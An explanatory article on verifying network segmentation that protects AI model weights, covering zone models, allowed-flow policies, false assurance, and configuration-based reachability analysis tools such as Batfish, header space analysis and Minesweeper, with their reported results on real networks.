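# Testing whether network segmentation holds in AI facilities: reachability analysis, segmentation tests and assumed-breach exercises

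## What it means for network zones to be separate

Network segmentation divides a computer network into zones, groups of systems under one access policy, with controls at the boundaries that determine which zone may open connections to which other. Companies that train large AI models use it to separate the laptops on which staff read email from the clusters that train the models and the storage that holds them. If someone takes over a laptop, the damage should stay within the office network. A diagram of the zones cannot establish that it would, because the diagram shows the intended design and the network's current rules may permit other connections.

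### Basic terms

Computers on a network exchange data in packets, each of which carries the addresses of its sender and destination. Most packets also carry a port, a number up to 65,535 that identifies a program at the destination. Remote login normally uses port 22, and encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443.

A firewall is a device or program that compares passing packets with a set of rules and forwards or drops them. Most firewalls also track connections, so once a laptop has opened a permitted connection to a server, the server's replies can pass without a separate rule. An access list is simpler. It is an ordered list of permit and deny rules on a router or switch, and normally the first rule that matches a packet determines whether it is forwarded or dropped.

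A jump host, or bastion host, is a machine at the edge of a protected zone. To work on a cluster inside the zone, a person logs in to the jump host from their laptop, and from there logs in to the cluster. The jump host opens a second connection, so no packet from the laptop travels past it. The purpose of a jump host is to let people work on the cluster without making it directly reachable from their laptops.

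### Why a developer keeps laptops away from weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to run a model over a thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights doesn't need the data, most of the computing or the research, and also avoids any restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to customers. The thief still needs the model's architecture, but RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

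Laptops are a bad place to store model weights. People open strangers' attachments on them, carry them through airports and plug things into them (RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device). RAND's benchmarks for AI developers have five security levels, and from the second level up, weights must be stored only on servers. Researchers also copy weights to other servers for convenience, so the developer must either prevent stray copies or search the network for them regularly. At the third level, which RAND aims at criminal syndicates and insiders, defenders must assume that attackers have access or capabilities nobody expected. That level should also reduce the risk of an outsider working through an employee's own device.

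Assuming a breach means treating a laptop as already compromised and asking how far the attacker can get from it. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, in nine groups. One group consists of ways around the main security system that a diagram of the zones would not show: an incorrect configuration, a less secure copy, and a less secure way to log in.

### The NIST model of four zones

A training cluster is a kind of high-performance computing system, and for those a published model exists. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide such a system into four zones:

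- The access zone contains the login machines, data transfer machines and web portals. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The high-performance computing zone is the pool of compute nodes, often with graphics processors, that fast networks join together.
- The data storage zone holds the large shared file systems.
- The management zone runs the job scheduler, the configuration databases, the logs and the other services that keep the system going. Ordinary users have no direct way in. Administrators log in to the access zone first and go on from there, for example through a bastion host.

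Guo and colleagues offer this division into zones as a conceptual guide. They strongly recommend several separate physical networks, but these do not match the zones one to one. A user network, for instance, connects machines in the access zone to compute nodes. Not every boundary has a firewall, and data transfer machines often operate without one in the path because it would slow the transfer.

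They also describe how much security still depends on the machines behind a boundary. With most of these file systems, the operating system of the node that mounts the file system (attaches it as if it were a local disk) enforces the permissions. A rogue machine that mounts one therefore controls all the data on it. Depending on the configuration, access to "root", the administrator account with full privileges, on a single compute node may also give root access to every system in the zones. Both warnings concern what happens after a packet arrives, and people want segmentation to do more than block packets.

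NIST has since added a companion document on security controls for such systems, with more detail on who may enter which zone. Under the public draft, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), users may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. They may read and write files through a mounted file system but may not log in to the storage servers. Outside connections go through the access zone, and the administrators' route into the management zone should not overlap with the users' route in. A privilege in one zone need not carry over to the next. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026) adapts 60 general security controls to these systems, and its stated purposes include safeguarding AI models.

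### An example with six zones

A hypothetical AI developer has six zones. The access hosts (A), training (T), storage (S) and management (M) zones follow the NIST model. Researchers use the machines in A as jump hosts, and the weights are in S. The other two zones are the office zone (O), where the laptops are, and a package mirror (P), a server that keeps local copies of open-source software so that the training machines don't need their own internet connection. In NIST's terms, O is part of the "broader organizational network" outside the computing system.

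Six zones give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Order matters because permission for O to open connections to A (written O→A) is separate from A→O. The developer's policy allows nine of these pairs and forbids the other 21. In the allowed-flow table below, each row is the zone that opens the connection and each column is the zone that receives it.

| From ↓ / To → | O | A | T | S | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
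| O (office) | · | remote login | no | no | no | no |
| A (access hosts) | no | · | login and jobs | no | packages | no |
| T (training) | no | no | · | files | packages | no |
| S (storage) | no | no | no | · | no | no |
| P (package mirror) | no | no | no | no | · | no |
| M (management) | no | administration | administration | administration | administration | · |

The mirror may also fetch software from the internet, which is a flow outside the thirty pairs. Guo and colleagues similarly allow users on a private network to download new software through a proxy, but they say the proxy can itself be a security risk.

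The entries specify services as well as zones. O→A permits only remote login, so if a laptop can load an administration page on an access host, the network violates the policy even though the pair O→A is in the table. An arrow points from the zone that may open a connection to the zone that receives it, but data can move the other way. For example, when a training machine opens a connection to storage under T→S, the replies carry the weights from S to T.

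No zone may open connections to M, not even A. This is stricter than the route Guo and colleagues describe, where administrators pass through the access zone. In the example, administrators work at machines inside M, so their path does not overlap with the researchers' path. The drawback is that M may open connections to four of the other five zones, and whoever controls M controls nearly everything.

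### Three things "the segmentation holds" can mean

If the developer's security team reports that the segmentation holds, the claim can mean more than one thing, and it is easy to switch between meanings without noticing.

On the narrowest reading, separation means that no forbidden packet passes. If a laptop in O sends packets to a storage server in S, on any port, none arrive. The same holds for the other 20 forbidden pairs, and for unlisted services on the nine permitted pairs. This is the packet claim, and it concerns firewalls, access lists and their equivalents in cloud and cluster software. Two methods provide evidence about it. Reachability analysis uses the configurations to calculate which packets could travel where, without sending any. It can cover every possible packet, but only on the network as the collected files describe it. A segmentation test sends probes across the boundary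 and records what gets through, so it tests the real equipment, but only with the probes somebody thought to send.

A developer who worries about theft wants a stronger claim to hold, which we can call the path claim: no chain of permitted steps leads from the laptop to the weights. For whole zones, this is false in the example, because the table permits O→A, A→T and T→S, which together form a path from O to S. The path exists by design, since researchers sit in O, their jobs run in T, and the jobs have to load weights from S. The path claim is therefore only worth making in a narrower form, such as "no chain that starts from an ordinary researcher's laptop and accounts gives whoever controls the laptop a copy of the weights".

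The allowed-flow table cannot show whether that narrower claim is true. That depends on which accounts work on which machines, on file permissions, and on what each service lets a caller do. RAND's third level, for instance, lets authorised users interact with weights only through software that makes copying harder, so the step T→S would still exist but would lose most of its value to a thief. The evidence for or against the path claim is a map of services and credentials, with a calculation of the transitive paths through it. The payment-card industry's definition of adequate segmentation also covers more than packet flows. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS?* (2014) treats a system as properly isolated only if its compromise could not affect the security of the protected zone.

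When managers say that network zones are separate, they probably mean that an intruder who tries to reach the model weights will fail or be noticed in time. This intruder claim depends on things that configuration files don't show, such as whether an alert fires, whether anybody reads it at three in the morning, and whether that person has the authority to cut a connection. The most direct evidence for or against it comes from an assumed-breach exercise, in which testers are given a foothold on a laptop and try to reach a stated objective.

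We can roughly estimate how quickly defenders must respond to stop a theft of model weights. RAND puts the weights of frontier models at terabytes and counts their size as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to monitor and prevent. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so moving it takes at least 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours, at 1 gigabit per second, about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Guo and colleagues give 10 and 100 gigabits per second as ordinary speeds for the slower file systems in a storage zone. An actual theft would take longer because the slowest link on the way out limits the speed and real transfers rarely run at full speed. Still, a team that needs an hour to respond would be in time on the 1-gigabit link and far too late on the faster ones.

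The claims can be true or false in almost any combination. If all 21 forbidden pairs are shut but a researcher's saved login opens a way along the permitted ones, the packet claim is true and the path claim is false. The intruder claim is still true if the monitoring team catches everyone who tries that route. The packet and path claims can also both be true while an intruder gets through by exploiting a software flaw in a service that the policy allows. No list of permissions includes that step, because it was never a permission. RAND's assumption of unexpected capabilities covers this case.

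### False assurance and false alarm

A test of any of these claims can give false assurance, where the result is "closed" but the path is open, or a false alarm, where the result is "open" but the path is closed.

Simple mistakes can make a test miss open paths between zones. If a tester tries only the thousand most common ports from O to S and finds them all closed, the remaining 64,000 or so are still untested. Someone may also have plugged the test laptop into a meeting-room network with tighter rules than the one researchers use. Ordinary firewall behaviour can cause false alarms too. Some firewalls answer a connection attempt on behalf of the server behind them, and a scanner may record that answer as an open port on a machine the packet never reached.

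A reachability analysis can make either error if its snapshot, the set of configurations collected at one moment, is missing a device. If the snapshot omits a firewall that blocks O→S, the analysis will show an open path where there is none, and if it omits a forgotten router that offers a way round the firewall, the analysis will miss a path that exists.

A false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon, but it tends to come to light because the engineer investigates it. False assurance can last until a better test or an intruder finds the opening, because nobody investigates a boundary that has just passed. Reporting everything remotely suspicious can also leave openings in place. Engineers who have chased forty false alarms will skim the next report, and if it contains a real opening, the result is much the same as if the test had missed it.

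Correct measurements can also lead to false assurance. Suppose all the probes from O to S fail because the boundary blocks them. This result is correct evidence for the packet claim on the probed ports. But if someone then summarizes it for management as "office machines cannot reach the weights", they are making the path claim, which is false because the chain through A and T still exists.

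## Calculating reachability from configurations

The configuration files of a network's routers and firewalls contain most of what determines where a packet can go. A program can therefore check the packet claim by calculation. Xie, Zhan and colleagues (2005), in *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks*, gave the problem a precise formulation, and later tools follow broadly the same steps:

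1. Collect a snapshot: the configuration of every device that forwards or filters packets, and a list of which devices are connected.
2. Derive each router's forwarding table from the routing configuration.
3. Turn each filter into the set of packet headers that it permits.
4. Start with every header the source zone could send, and push this set along every path to the destination zone, removing what the filters drop.
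5. Intersect what arrives with the set that the policy forbids.
6. If anything remains, return an example packet. If nothing remains, report that no forbidden packet can arrive.

The usual alternative is to send test packets with tools such as ping and traceroute, but Xie and colleagues point out that these check only the path the routers are using at the time.

### One filter as a set of headers

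An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, and people write it as four numbers from 0 to 255. The suffix /16 means the first 16 bits are fixed, so 10.1.0.0/16 covers the 65,536 addresses from 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.255.255. Suppose the developer in the six-zone example uses this range for the office zone (O) and 10.4.0.0/16 for storage (S). The policy forbids O→S. A firewall between the two zones has three rules, which it checks in order.

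| Rule | Action | Source | Destination | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permit | any | 10.4.9.0/24 | TCP port 443 |
| 2 | deny | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.4.0.0/16 | any |
| 3 | permit | any | any | any |

TCP is the protocol that carries remote logins and most web traffic. Rule 1 might be an exception somebody added because they once needed to load a web page from a storage server. An engineer who skims the list and sees rule 2 could easily conclude that the boundary is shut.

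We can check this by counting headers. The relevant parts of a TCP header are the source and destination addresses (32 bits each) and the source and destination ports (16 bits each). For a packet from O to S, the first 16 bits of each address are fixed. That leaves 16 free bits in each address and 16 in each port, or 64 in total, so the forbidden set F contains 2⁶⁴ TCP headers.

Let M1, M2 and M3 be the sets of headers that fit the pattern of each rule, ignoring the order. Since the first match wins, the filter permits

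P = M1 ∪ (M3 − (M1 ∪ M2)).

Every header in F is also in M2, so the second part of P contains none of them, and P ∩ F is M1 ∩ F. A header in that set has 16 free bits in its source address, 8 in its destination address, 16 in its source port and none in its destination port. That makes 40 free bits, or 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) open headers, which is one in every 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) headers in F.

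If the developer swaps rules 1 and 2, the deny rule matches every header in F before the permit rule can apply, so P ∩ F is empty even though the file contains the same three rules.

If packets were sent with random office addresses, storage addresses and ports, it would take about 16.8 million of them, on average, to get one through. Competent testers don't choose packets at random, and one who tries port 443 on every storage address will find the 256 open ones. The calculation finds them even if nobody thinks to try port 443.

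The documentation for Batfish, an open-source analysis tool, gives a similar example in which an access list should let a subnet of 256 addresses reach a name server. A check with one representative address, 10.10.10.1, shows the traffic as permitted. A search over the whole subnet returns a packet from 10.10.10.42, which an earlier rule denies. The tool can also list rules that no packet will match because earlier rules match all the same packets first. If rule 1 above named the office as its source, it would appear on that list after the swap.

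An empty search result is a guarantee only about the headers included in the search. One example in Batfish's documentation concludes from an empty result that only file-sharing traffic can pass from one zone to another, but its query covers only TCP packets from a single source address to 256 destinations. The result doesn't support that conclusion unless those are the only addresses in the two zones.

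### Forwarding tables and paths

A filter affects only the packets that routers send to it. Each router has a forwarding table, which lists the outgoing link for each range of destination addresses. Engineers enter some routes by hand. Routers work out the rest by exchanging messages, often through OSPF, which finds the shortest path within an organisation, or BGP, which connects organisations and lets each one choose which neighbours' routes to prefer. The configuration files contain the inputs to these protocols, so a program has to calculate the resulting tables.

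*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues) describes how Batfish calculates reachability from configurations. The program translates the configurations into logical facts and rules, and adds assumptions about which links are up and which routes the neighbouring networks announce. It then applies the rules repeatedly until no new facts appear. The final facts include what each router does with a given packet. Because the calculation needs only files, it also works for a configuration that nobody has installed yet.

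Fogel and colleagues use a university's configurations to give an example of an error that nobody would see in a single file. The operators want to keep one part of the network from reaching a private subnet, so they configure one router with a route that discards packets for the subnet. That router also announces the route to its neighbours. A router elsewhere, whose users are supposed to have access, now has two equal-cost routes to the subnet, one of which leads to the router that discards the packets. It splits its traffic between them, so some connections work and others fail.

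Xie and colleagues combine routing and filtering by treating a route as a kind of filter. If a router has no route that could send packets for some destination out on a given link, the effect is the same as a rule on that link that drops them. Each link from a router u to a router v then has a single set F(u,v), the packets that can cross it. A packet can travel a whole path only if it is in the set of every link along the way, and it can arrive if at least one path carries it. The packets that can get from i to j are therefore

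R(i,j) = ⋃ over all paths from i to j of ( ⋂ over all links (u,v) on the path of F(u,v) ).

Even a modest network can have far too many paths to list. The program instead works backwards from the destination, and each round allows one more hop:

Rₖ(i,j) = Rₖ₋₁(i,j) ∪ ⋃ over all u of ( F(i,u) ∩ Rₖ₋₁(u,j) ).

Here Rₖ(i,j) is the set of packets that can get from i to j in at most k hops. This is a standard shortest-path algorithm with intersection in place of addition and union in place of the minimum. It is fast enough for the networks Xie and colleagues had in mind, which have up to about 1,000 routers.

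The set of packets that can get through a network changes when links fail or neighbours change their routing announcements. Xie and colleagues define an upper bound, which contains every packet that gets through in at least one routing state, and a lower bound, which contains the packets that get through in all of them. Segmentation depends on the upper bound, because a packet outside it cannot arrive in any routing state. The upper bound is hard to calculate exactly, but overestimating it is safe, so a program can ignore routing and treat every link as usable. This will cause some false alarms, but the researchers consider those much better than missed openings.

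In one of their examples, a company has two sales offices, and a filter on one office's link stops multicast traffic (packets addressed to many receivers at once) from leaving. The company then plans two backup links. The upper bound on reachability from that office to the headquarters grows, because some multicast traffic could leave over a backup link. Ping and traceroute would miss this opening unless somebody shut down a working link, since packets use the backup links only after a failure.

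### Header space analysis

Some devices rewrite packets as they forward them. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, built a model with rewriting as a basic operation. They ignore what the header fields mean and treat a header as a string of L bits, or a point in the space {0,1}ᴸ. They write sets of headers as wildcard expressions, which are strings of 0, 1 and x, where x matches either bit. The open headers in the worked filter form one such expression, with 40 x's.

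Operations on these sets work bit by bit. In an intersection, an x takes the value of the other expression's bit, and the result is empty if one expression has a 0 where the other has a 1. For example, 11000xxx ∩ xx00010x = 1100010x. Subtraction can leave more than one expression, as in 100xxxxx − 10011xxx = 1000xxxx ∪ 100x0xxx.

Each device becomes a transfer function T. It takes a header h that arrives on an interface p and gives the headers and interfaces on which the packet leaves:

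T(h,p) = {(h₁,p₁), (h₂,p₂), …}.

The result is empty if the device drops the packet, and has several members if the device sends out copies. Another function, Γ, represents the cabling and moves a header from one end of a link to the other without changing it. The headers that arrive after a path through devices 1 to n are

Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h,p)) …))).

The program starts with a header made entirely of x's, which represents every packet the source could send, and applies the functions along every path to the destination. If no headers remain at the end of any path, no packet from the source can reach the destination.

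Whatever remains describes packets as they look on arrival. To find out what the source would have to send, the program applies the functions in reverse. Kazemian and colleagues work through a small network with 8-bit headers, where one device changes a leading 100 to 010. The destination can receive 10010x10 and 01011x10, which the source would have to send as 10010x10 and 10011x10 respectively.

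Filters split the sets of headers into pieces. In the worst case, a set of R₁ expressions passing through a device with R₂ rules becomes R₁ × R₂ expressions. Kazemian and colleagues argue that each piece matches only a few rules in practice. If so, the running time grows roughly as dR², where d is the largest number of hops and R is the largest number of rules in a device. Testing every header separately would take on the order of 2ᴸ steps, where L is the header length in bits.

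They tried their program on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access-list rules. On a laptop, it took 151 seconds to build the transfer functions and 13 seconds to calculate what could pass from the student dormitories' router to the computer science department's. The result confirmed all the restrictions that the administrator had described in the configuration file's comments. (Nobody maintains the original code, Hassel-Public, any more.)

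### Decision diagrams and solvers

Wildcard expressions are one way to handle large sets of headers, but the two main methods for calculating reachability are binary decision diagrams and satisfiability solvers.

A binary decision diagram represents a set as a graph of tests. Each node tests one bit of the header and has one branch for 0 and another for 1, and every route through the graph ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". The program merges identical parts of the graph and leaves out tests that make no difference. In the worked filter, the open headers have fixed values in 56 of the 96 address and port bits, so a diagram with 56 tests represents all 1.1 trillion of them. If the program always tests the bits in the same order, equal sets have identical diagrams, so it can very quickly check whether two sets are equal or whether a set is empty. However, some sets need enormous diagrams,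 especially if the bits are tested in a poor order.

A satisfiability solver can check the boundary without building the set. It receives a formula with a true-or-false variable for each header bit, and the formula is true when a packet can travel from O to S and the policy forbids it. The solver searches for values that make the formula true, and any it finds describe a packet that violates the policy. If it proves that no such values exist, no forbidden packet can cross the boundary, whatever its header. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (Qadir and Hasan, 2013) notes that satisfiability was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance, but that solvers handle most practical instances efficiently.

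The engines also differ in what they return. Kazemian and colleagues object that a solver gives a single counterexample, while a method that calculates sets gives all the offending headers. An engineer looking for the faulty rule would rather see "TCP port 443 to 10.4.9.0/24" than one packet from one laptop. With a solver, the engineer fixes the first opening and runs the program again to look for another.

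Tools can save work with either engine by grouping packets that every device treats the same way. *Plankton* (Prabhu, Chou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two announced address ranges divide all 4.3 billion IPv4 destinations into three classes, so the program needs to analyse only three cases. The worked filter divides TCP packets from office to storage into two classes, those that match rule 1 and those that don't.

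### Covering many routing outcomes at once

A boundary that is closed today may open when a link fails or a neighbouring network announces a new route. Checking every possibility separately is impractical, since even 50 links, each either working or failed, have 2⁵⁰ combinations. Some BGP configurations can also settle into more than one stable state, and Prabhu and colleagues warn that a simulation follows only one of them.

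Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, get round this by putting the routing itself into the solver's formula. Their tool, Minesweeper, has variables for the packet's header, for the announcements that neighbouring networks might send, and for whether each link has failed. Constraints describe how each router filters announcements, chooses the best route, passes it on and applies its access lists. Together they form a formula N, whose solutions are the stable states of the network. If P is the property the operator wants, such as "no office router can reach storage", the tool gives the solver

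N ∧ ¬P.

A solution gives a packet, a set of announcements and a set of failed links under which P is false. If there is no solution, P holds in every stable state. An operator who cares only about a few links failing at once can add a constraint that at most k links have failed.

The upper bound that Xie and colleagues defined also covers every routing outcome, but a rough estimate of it includes paths that the routers would never select. Minesweeper models route selection much more closely, so it should raise fewer false alarms.

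Beckett and colleagues ran Minesweeper on 152 networks of a large cloud provider, each with between 2 and 25 routers. The networks had been in operation for years, so the researchers expected the easy bugs to be gone. They didn't have the operators' own policies, so they checked for behaviour they thought any such network should have, and found 120 violations. In 67 of them, a neighbouring network could send an announcement that would divert traffic meant for a router's management interface, the address through which administrators log in to it. An ordinary test would miss this unless a neighbour happened to be sending such an announcement at the time. In another 29, a router's access list had an extra or missing entry compared with those of routers doing the same job. In the last 24, a filter dropped traffic deep inside the network, and most of these were merely inefficient.

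It is less clear how well the method works on large networks. Beckett and colleagues report that Minesweeper checked each property in under five minutes on synthetic data centres with up to 405 routers. Prabhu and colleagues, who built a rival tool called Plankton, report that the same approach took more than four hours to check a 245-device network for forwarding loops. The two groups checked different properties, so the time probably depends a lot on which property is checked. Plankton runs a simplified version of the routing protocols and systematically explores the different outcomes they can produce. Prabhu and colleagues report times of less than a second for it on networks with over 300 devices.

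Both tools analyze only stable states. After a link fails, routers need time to agree on new routes, and meanwhile packets may take paths that neither calculation includes.

### Address translation and stateful firewalls

Address translation replaces the addresses in passing packets, often so that many machines can share one address. This can defeat a correct filter. If the developer swaps rules 1 and 2, the firewall blocks everything from office to storage. But somebody might later install a translating device between the office and the firewall that replaces every office source address with 10.2.0.5, an address in the access zone. Rule 2 only matches sources in 10.1.0.0/16, so it would no longer apply, and rule 3 would permit the packets. Office packets with any of the 2⁶⁴ forbidden headers could then reach storage, even though the firewall's rules are unchanged.

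A program that searched the packets arriving at storage for office addresses would find none, because address translation has replaced them, and would report the boundary as closed. The analysis must trace the arriving packets back through the translation and compare the policy with the packets as the office machines send them.

Tracing back is awkward, because a translation may turn different packets into the same one, and its result may depend on which addresses and ports are free at that moment. Xie and colleagues therefore define the inverse of a translation t generously. If t(p) is the set of packets that p might become, then

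t⁻¹(S) = { p : t(p) ∩ S ≠ ∅ },

which is every packet that the translation could possibly turn into a member of S (here any set of packets). In header space analysis, the model can set the translated source port to all x's, which covers every port the device might choose. Both methods may include packets that the real device would never produce. That can cause a false alarm, but it can't hide an opening.

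A stateful firewall tracks connections, so it lets an access host's replies back to the laptop even though the allowed-flow table forbids A→O. Xie and colleagues can't represent this tracking in their framework, so they calculate reachability twice. The first calculation assumes that no connection has been opened from the inside, so the firewall blocks everything from outside. The second assumes that a connection exists, so the firewall lets matching packets through. The policy is about who may open connections, so the developer should compare the allowed-flow table with the first calculation.

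An access list doesn't track connections, so an engineer has to permit replies by their headers, for example by allowing TCP packets from A to O with source port 22. Unless the rule also checks the TCP flags that distinguish a reply from a new connection, any program on an access host that sends from port 22 can open connections to every port on every laptop. Reachability analysis will correctly report A→O as open in this case, even if the engineer only meant to allow replies.

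### Comparing two snapshots before a change

The analysis can check reachability against the allowed-flow table. An engineer who changes the network also wants to know that the change has no side effects, but listing everything that should stay the same is impractical.

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, describe a change to a cloud provider's backbone that took four attempts over three weeks. The engineers wanted to move one group of traffic away from a geographic region. The first attempt had no effect because routers in that region had a setting, unknown to the engineers, that favored the old route. The second attempt moved the traffic, but a typo moved other traffic as well. While dealing with that, the engineers missed that the intended traffic still passed through part of the region. They noticed this on the third attempt and fixed it on the fourth.

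These engineers had a verification tool, but it compared one snapshot with a specification. To rule out side effects, they would have had to specify the paths of about a million classes of traffic. Instead, they inspected lists of differences by hand. A list could have more than 10,000 entries, and an experienced engineer can check only tens a day.

Xu and colleagues built Rela, a tool that takes as input a snapshot of the network before a change, a snapshot of the planned result, and a specification of how the two should differ. The specification names the paths that should change and states that all other traffic stays the same, which takes little text even for a large network. Rela converts the specification and the snapshots into finite automata (simple abstract machines that here accept or reject paths) and checks whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, it returns example flows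 and their paths. Xu and colleagues evaluated Rela using data on seven months of complex, high-risk changes to a backbone with over 1,000 routers. The specification needed fewer than ten terms for 93% of the changes, and Rela validated 80% of the changes within 20 minutes. It doesn't yet handle stateful firewalls.

Minesweeper can also compare two sets of configurations. It puts two copies of the network into one formula, gives both the same announcements from outside, and checks that both make the same forwarding decisions. This covers all stable routing outcomes, whereas Rela compares forwarding in two particular snapshots.

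An AI developer could run such a comparison before approving any change to a boundary. If a ticket asks for a new package server that the access hosts can reach, the comparison should show new traffic from A to P and nothing else. If the engineer also puts a permit rule above the deny rule on the storage firewall, the comparison will show new traffic from O to S. The comparison won't find old mistakes. If the 2⁴⁰ headers were open both before and after the change, it will show no difference for them. The developer still needs to check each new snapshot against the allowed-flow table.

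### What a proof of isolation depends on

An empty result for office and storage proves that no packet in the forbidden set can get from O to S, provided that three conditions hold: the snapshot includes every device and link that can carry packets from O to S, each real device forwards no packet that its model would drop, and the network is still in the state that the snapshot describes. The calculation doesn't check these conditions, so the developer has to find other evidence for them.

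A complete inventory is hard to compile. Configuration files sometimes hint that something is missing, for example by referring to a neighbouring router that has no file of its own. But a cable run between two racks may leave no trace in any file. A server with one network card in the office zone and another in the training zone is a router if its operating system forwards packets between them, but it probably isn't listed as one. Training clusters have many machines that could do this, because compute nodes are often connected to several physical networks.

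The device model has to permit everything the real device permits, or the analysis may give false assurance. If the model permits more, the analysis may raise a false alarm. Xie and colleagues counted more than 200 versions of router software in 31 networks, and mention that Cisco had added steps to the standard procedure for choosing a BGP route. Mai, Khurshid and colleagues, in *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater*, note that analysing configurations can't find bugs in router software. They instead analyse the routers' actual forwarding state, which can reveal wrong table entries caused by such bugs. Neither approach would detect hardware that fails to follow its forwarding table, and the analysis program may have bugs too.

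The snapshot also has to be current. Kazemian and colleagues acknowledge that a program that analyzes periodic snapshots can detect only problems that last longer than the interval between them. If the developer collects files every night and an engineer opens O→S at 10 a.m. and closes it at 4 p.m., the analysis will miss it. A snapshot can also include a temporary state that hides a problem. At Stanford, the researchers deliberately left out the addresses that switches learn from traffic and later forget, which revealed forwarding loops that those entries had masked.

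Recalculating after a change can be very fast. *VERCEL* (Singh, Sharma and Gumaste, 2024) reports verification times of around 500 microseconds on a synthetic network of 2,000 nodes. At that speed, the age of the result depends almost entirely on how often the developer collects the configurations.

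## What reachability analysis has found in operating networks

Batfish had its first detailed trial on two university networks whose operators knew of no errors in them. The core of the first network has 21 routers and connects 52 departments and other units, such as libraries and dormitories. The second has 17 routers. Fogel and colleagues wanted checks that needed little or no input from the operators, so they looked for three kinds of inconsistency:

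- Packets with the same header arrive on one path, but a router drops them on another path of equal cost.
- Packets that normally arrive stop arriving when a single interface fails.
- After a department disconnects, some other part of the network still accepts packets for its addresses.

| Network | Inconsistency | Violations | Operators confirmed as undesired | Operators fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
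| First | between paths | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| First | after a failure | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| First | of address ownership | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Second | between paths | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Second | after a failure | 77 | 18 | 0 |

The violations total 191, of which the operators confirmed 119 and fixed 33. Many share a cause. For example, the 32 in the first row are of only four kinds.

The most serious error was a typo in a router's configuration. The router was supposed to accept a department's route announcements only if they were on a certain list, but the configuration misspelled the list's name. If a list doesn't exist, this type of router accepts every announcement. The department could therefore have diverted some traffic meant for other departments. The operators fixed the error.

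Most of the violations concern reliability, but inconsistency between paths also matters for segmentation. In the second network, some traffic could reach the same destination through either of two routers, and the filters on one path denied packets that the other allowed. Routers usually choose between equal paths according to a packet's addresses and ports, so a packet sent from a different source port may take a different path. If filters were inconsistent in this way at a boundary between zones, a tester's probe could be blocked even though an intruder's packet could get through.

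All 72 violations that the operators didn't confirm are in the two failure rows. In some cases a backup link would have cost too much, and in others a backup existed but the operators didn't let certain traffic use it. Five of the 26 kinds of failure violation in the second network came from a wrong assumption in Batfish about how virtual networks use physical interfaces. The operators left many confirmed errors unfixed because the repair was complex, needed new hardware, or might have broken something else.

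The analysis was slow. Batfish took 238 minutes to calculate the forwarding tables of the first network and 37 minutes for the second. The failure check needed a new set of tables for each interface that might fail, and the first network had 199 such interfaces. Calculating these tables one after another, at 238 minutes per set, would take about 33 days, although separate machines can calculate them in parallel.

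### Batfish in industrial use

The developers of Batfish later turned it into a commercial-grade tool and replaced most of its engine. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up Datalog, the logic language in which they had written the original rules. A Datalog programmer states facts and rules, and an engine decides the order in which to apply them. That was convenient for a prototype, but BGP's choice of route depends on the routes that OSPF has found inside the network. If the engine calculated the BGP routes first, it might have to redo them when the OSPF routes changed. The engine also kept every intermediate route in memory, including those it had rejected. Some routing policies use arithmetic and text patterns that Datalog could barely express.

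On some networks the calculation never finished. This can happen when two border routers each prefer to send traffic through the other. If a program simulates them in lockstep, both switch to the other's route, withdraw their own, and then have to switch back, over and over. Real routers rarely act at exactly the same time, so a real network settles. The new engine, written in ordinary Java, never lets two neighbouring routers exchange routes in the same step. It gives the same answer each time, which helps with debugging, but the real outcome in such a network depends on which router receives an announcement first.

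The new engine calculated forwarding tables 1,500 times faster than the old one. Checking a property became 12 times faster, because binary decision diagrams replaced the solver. Brown and colleagues measured both figures on a single network, the first of the two universities, since the old code couldn't read the configurations of the other networks they had. They then timed the new version on 11 real networks, using a laptop. Five of them give an idea of the range:

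| Network | Devices | Routes | Reading the files | Calculating forwarding tables | Finding all sources that can reach one destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 75 | 69,000 | 11 s | 6 s | 1.3 ms |
| Hybrid cloud | 217 | 14,000 | 2 s | 2 s | 0.1 ms |
| Backbone | 244 | 774,000 | 14 s | 12 s | 17 ms |
| Data centre | 1,283 | 180,000 | 47 s | 48 s | 8 ms |
| Data centre | 2,735 | 15.9 million | 72 s | 201 s | 53 ms |

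The last column leaves out a preparatory step that Batfish does once per snapshot, which took 19 seconds on the largest network. With that step included, Batfish takes just under five minutes to read the files, calculate the tables and answer queries about 100 destinations. An AI developer with a few thousand network devices could therefore check every forbidden pair after every change.

Whether the developer can check a change before making it depends more on how its engineers work. Only a minority of organisations generate and test changes automatically. Where engineers work by hand, the exact text of a change may not exist until an engineer logs in to the router and types it. Checking it in advance takes extra effort, so engineers tend to do it only for high-risk changes. But the benefit can be large. One engineer wanted to change how a network connected to its internet provider, and thought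 that only two border devices needed new configurations. Batfish showed that the routing policies of other devices interacted with the change, and after several rounds the engineer had changed ten devices.

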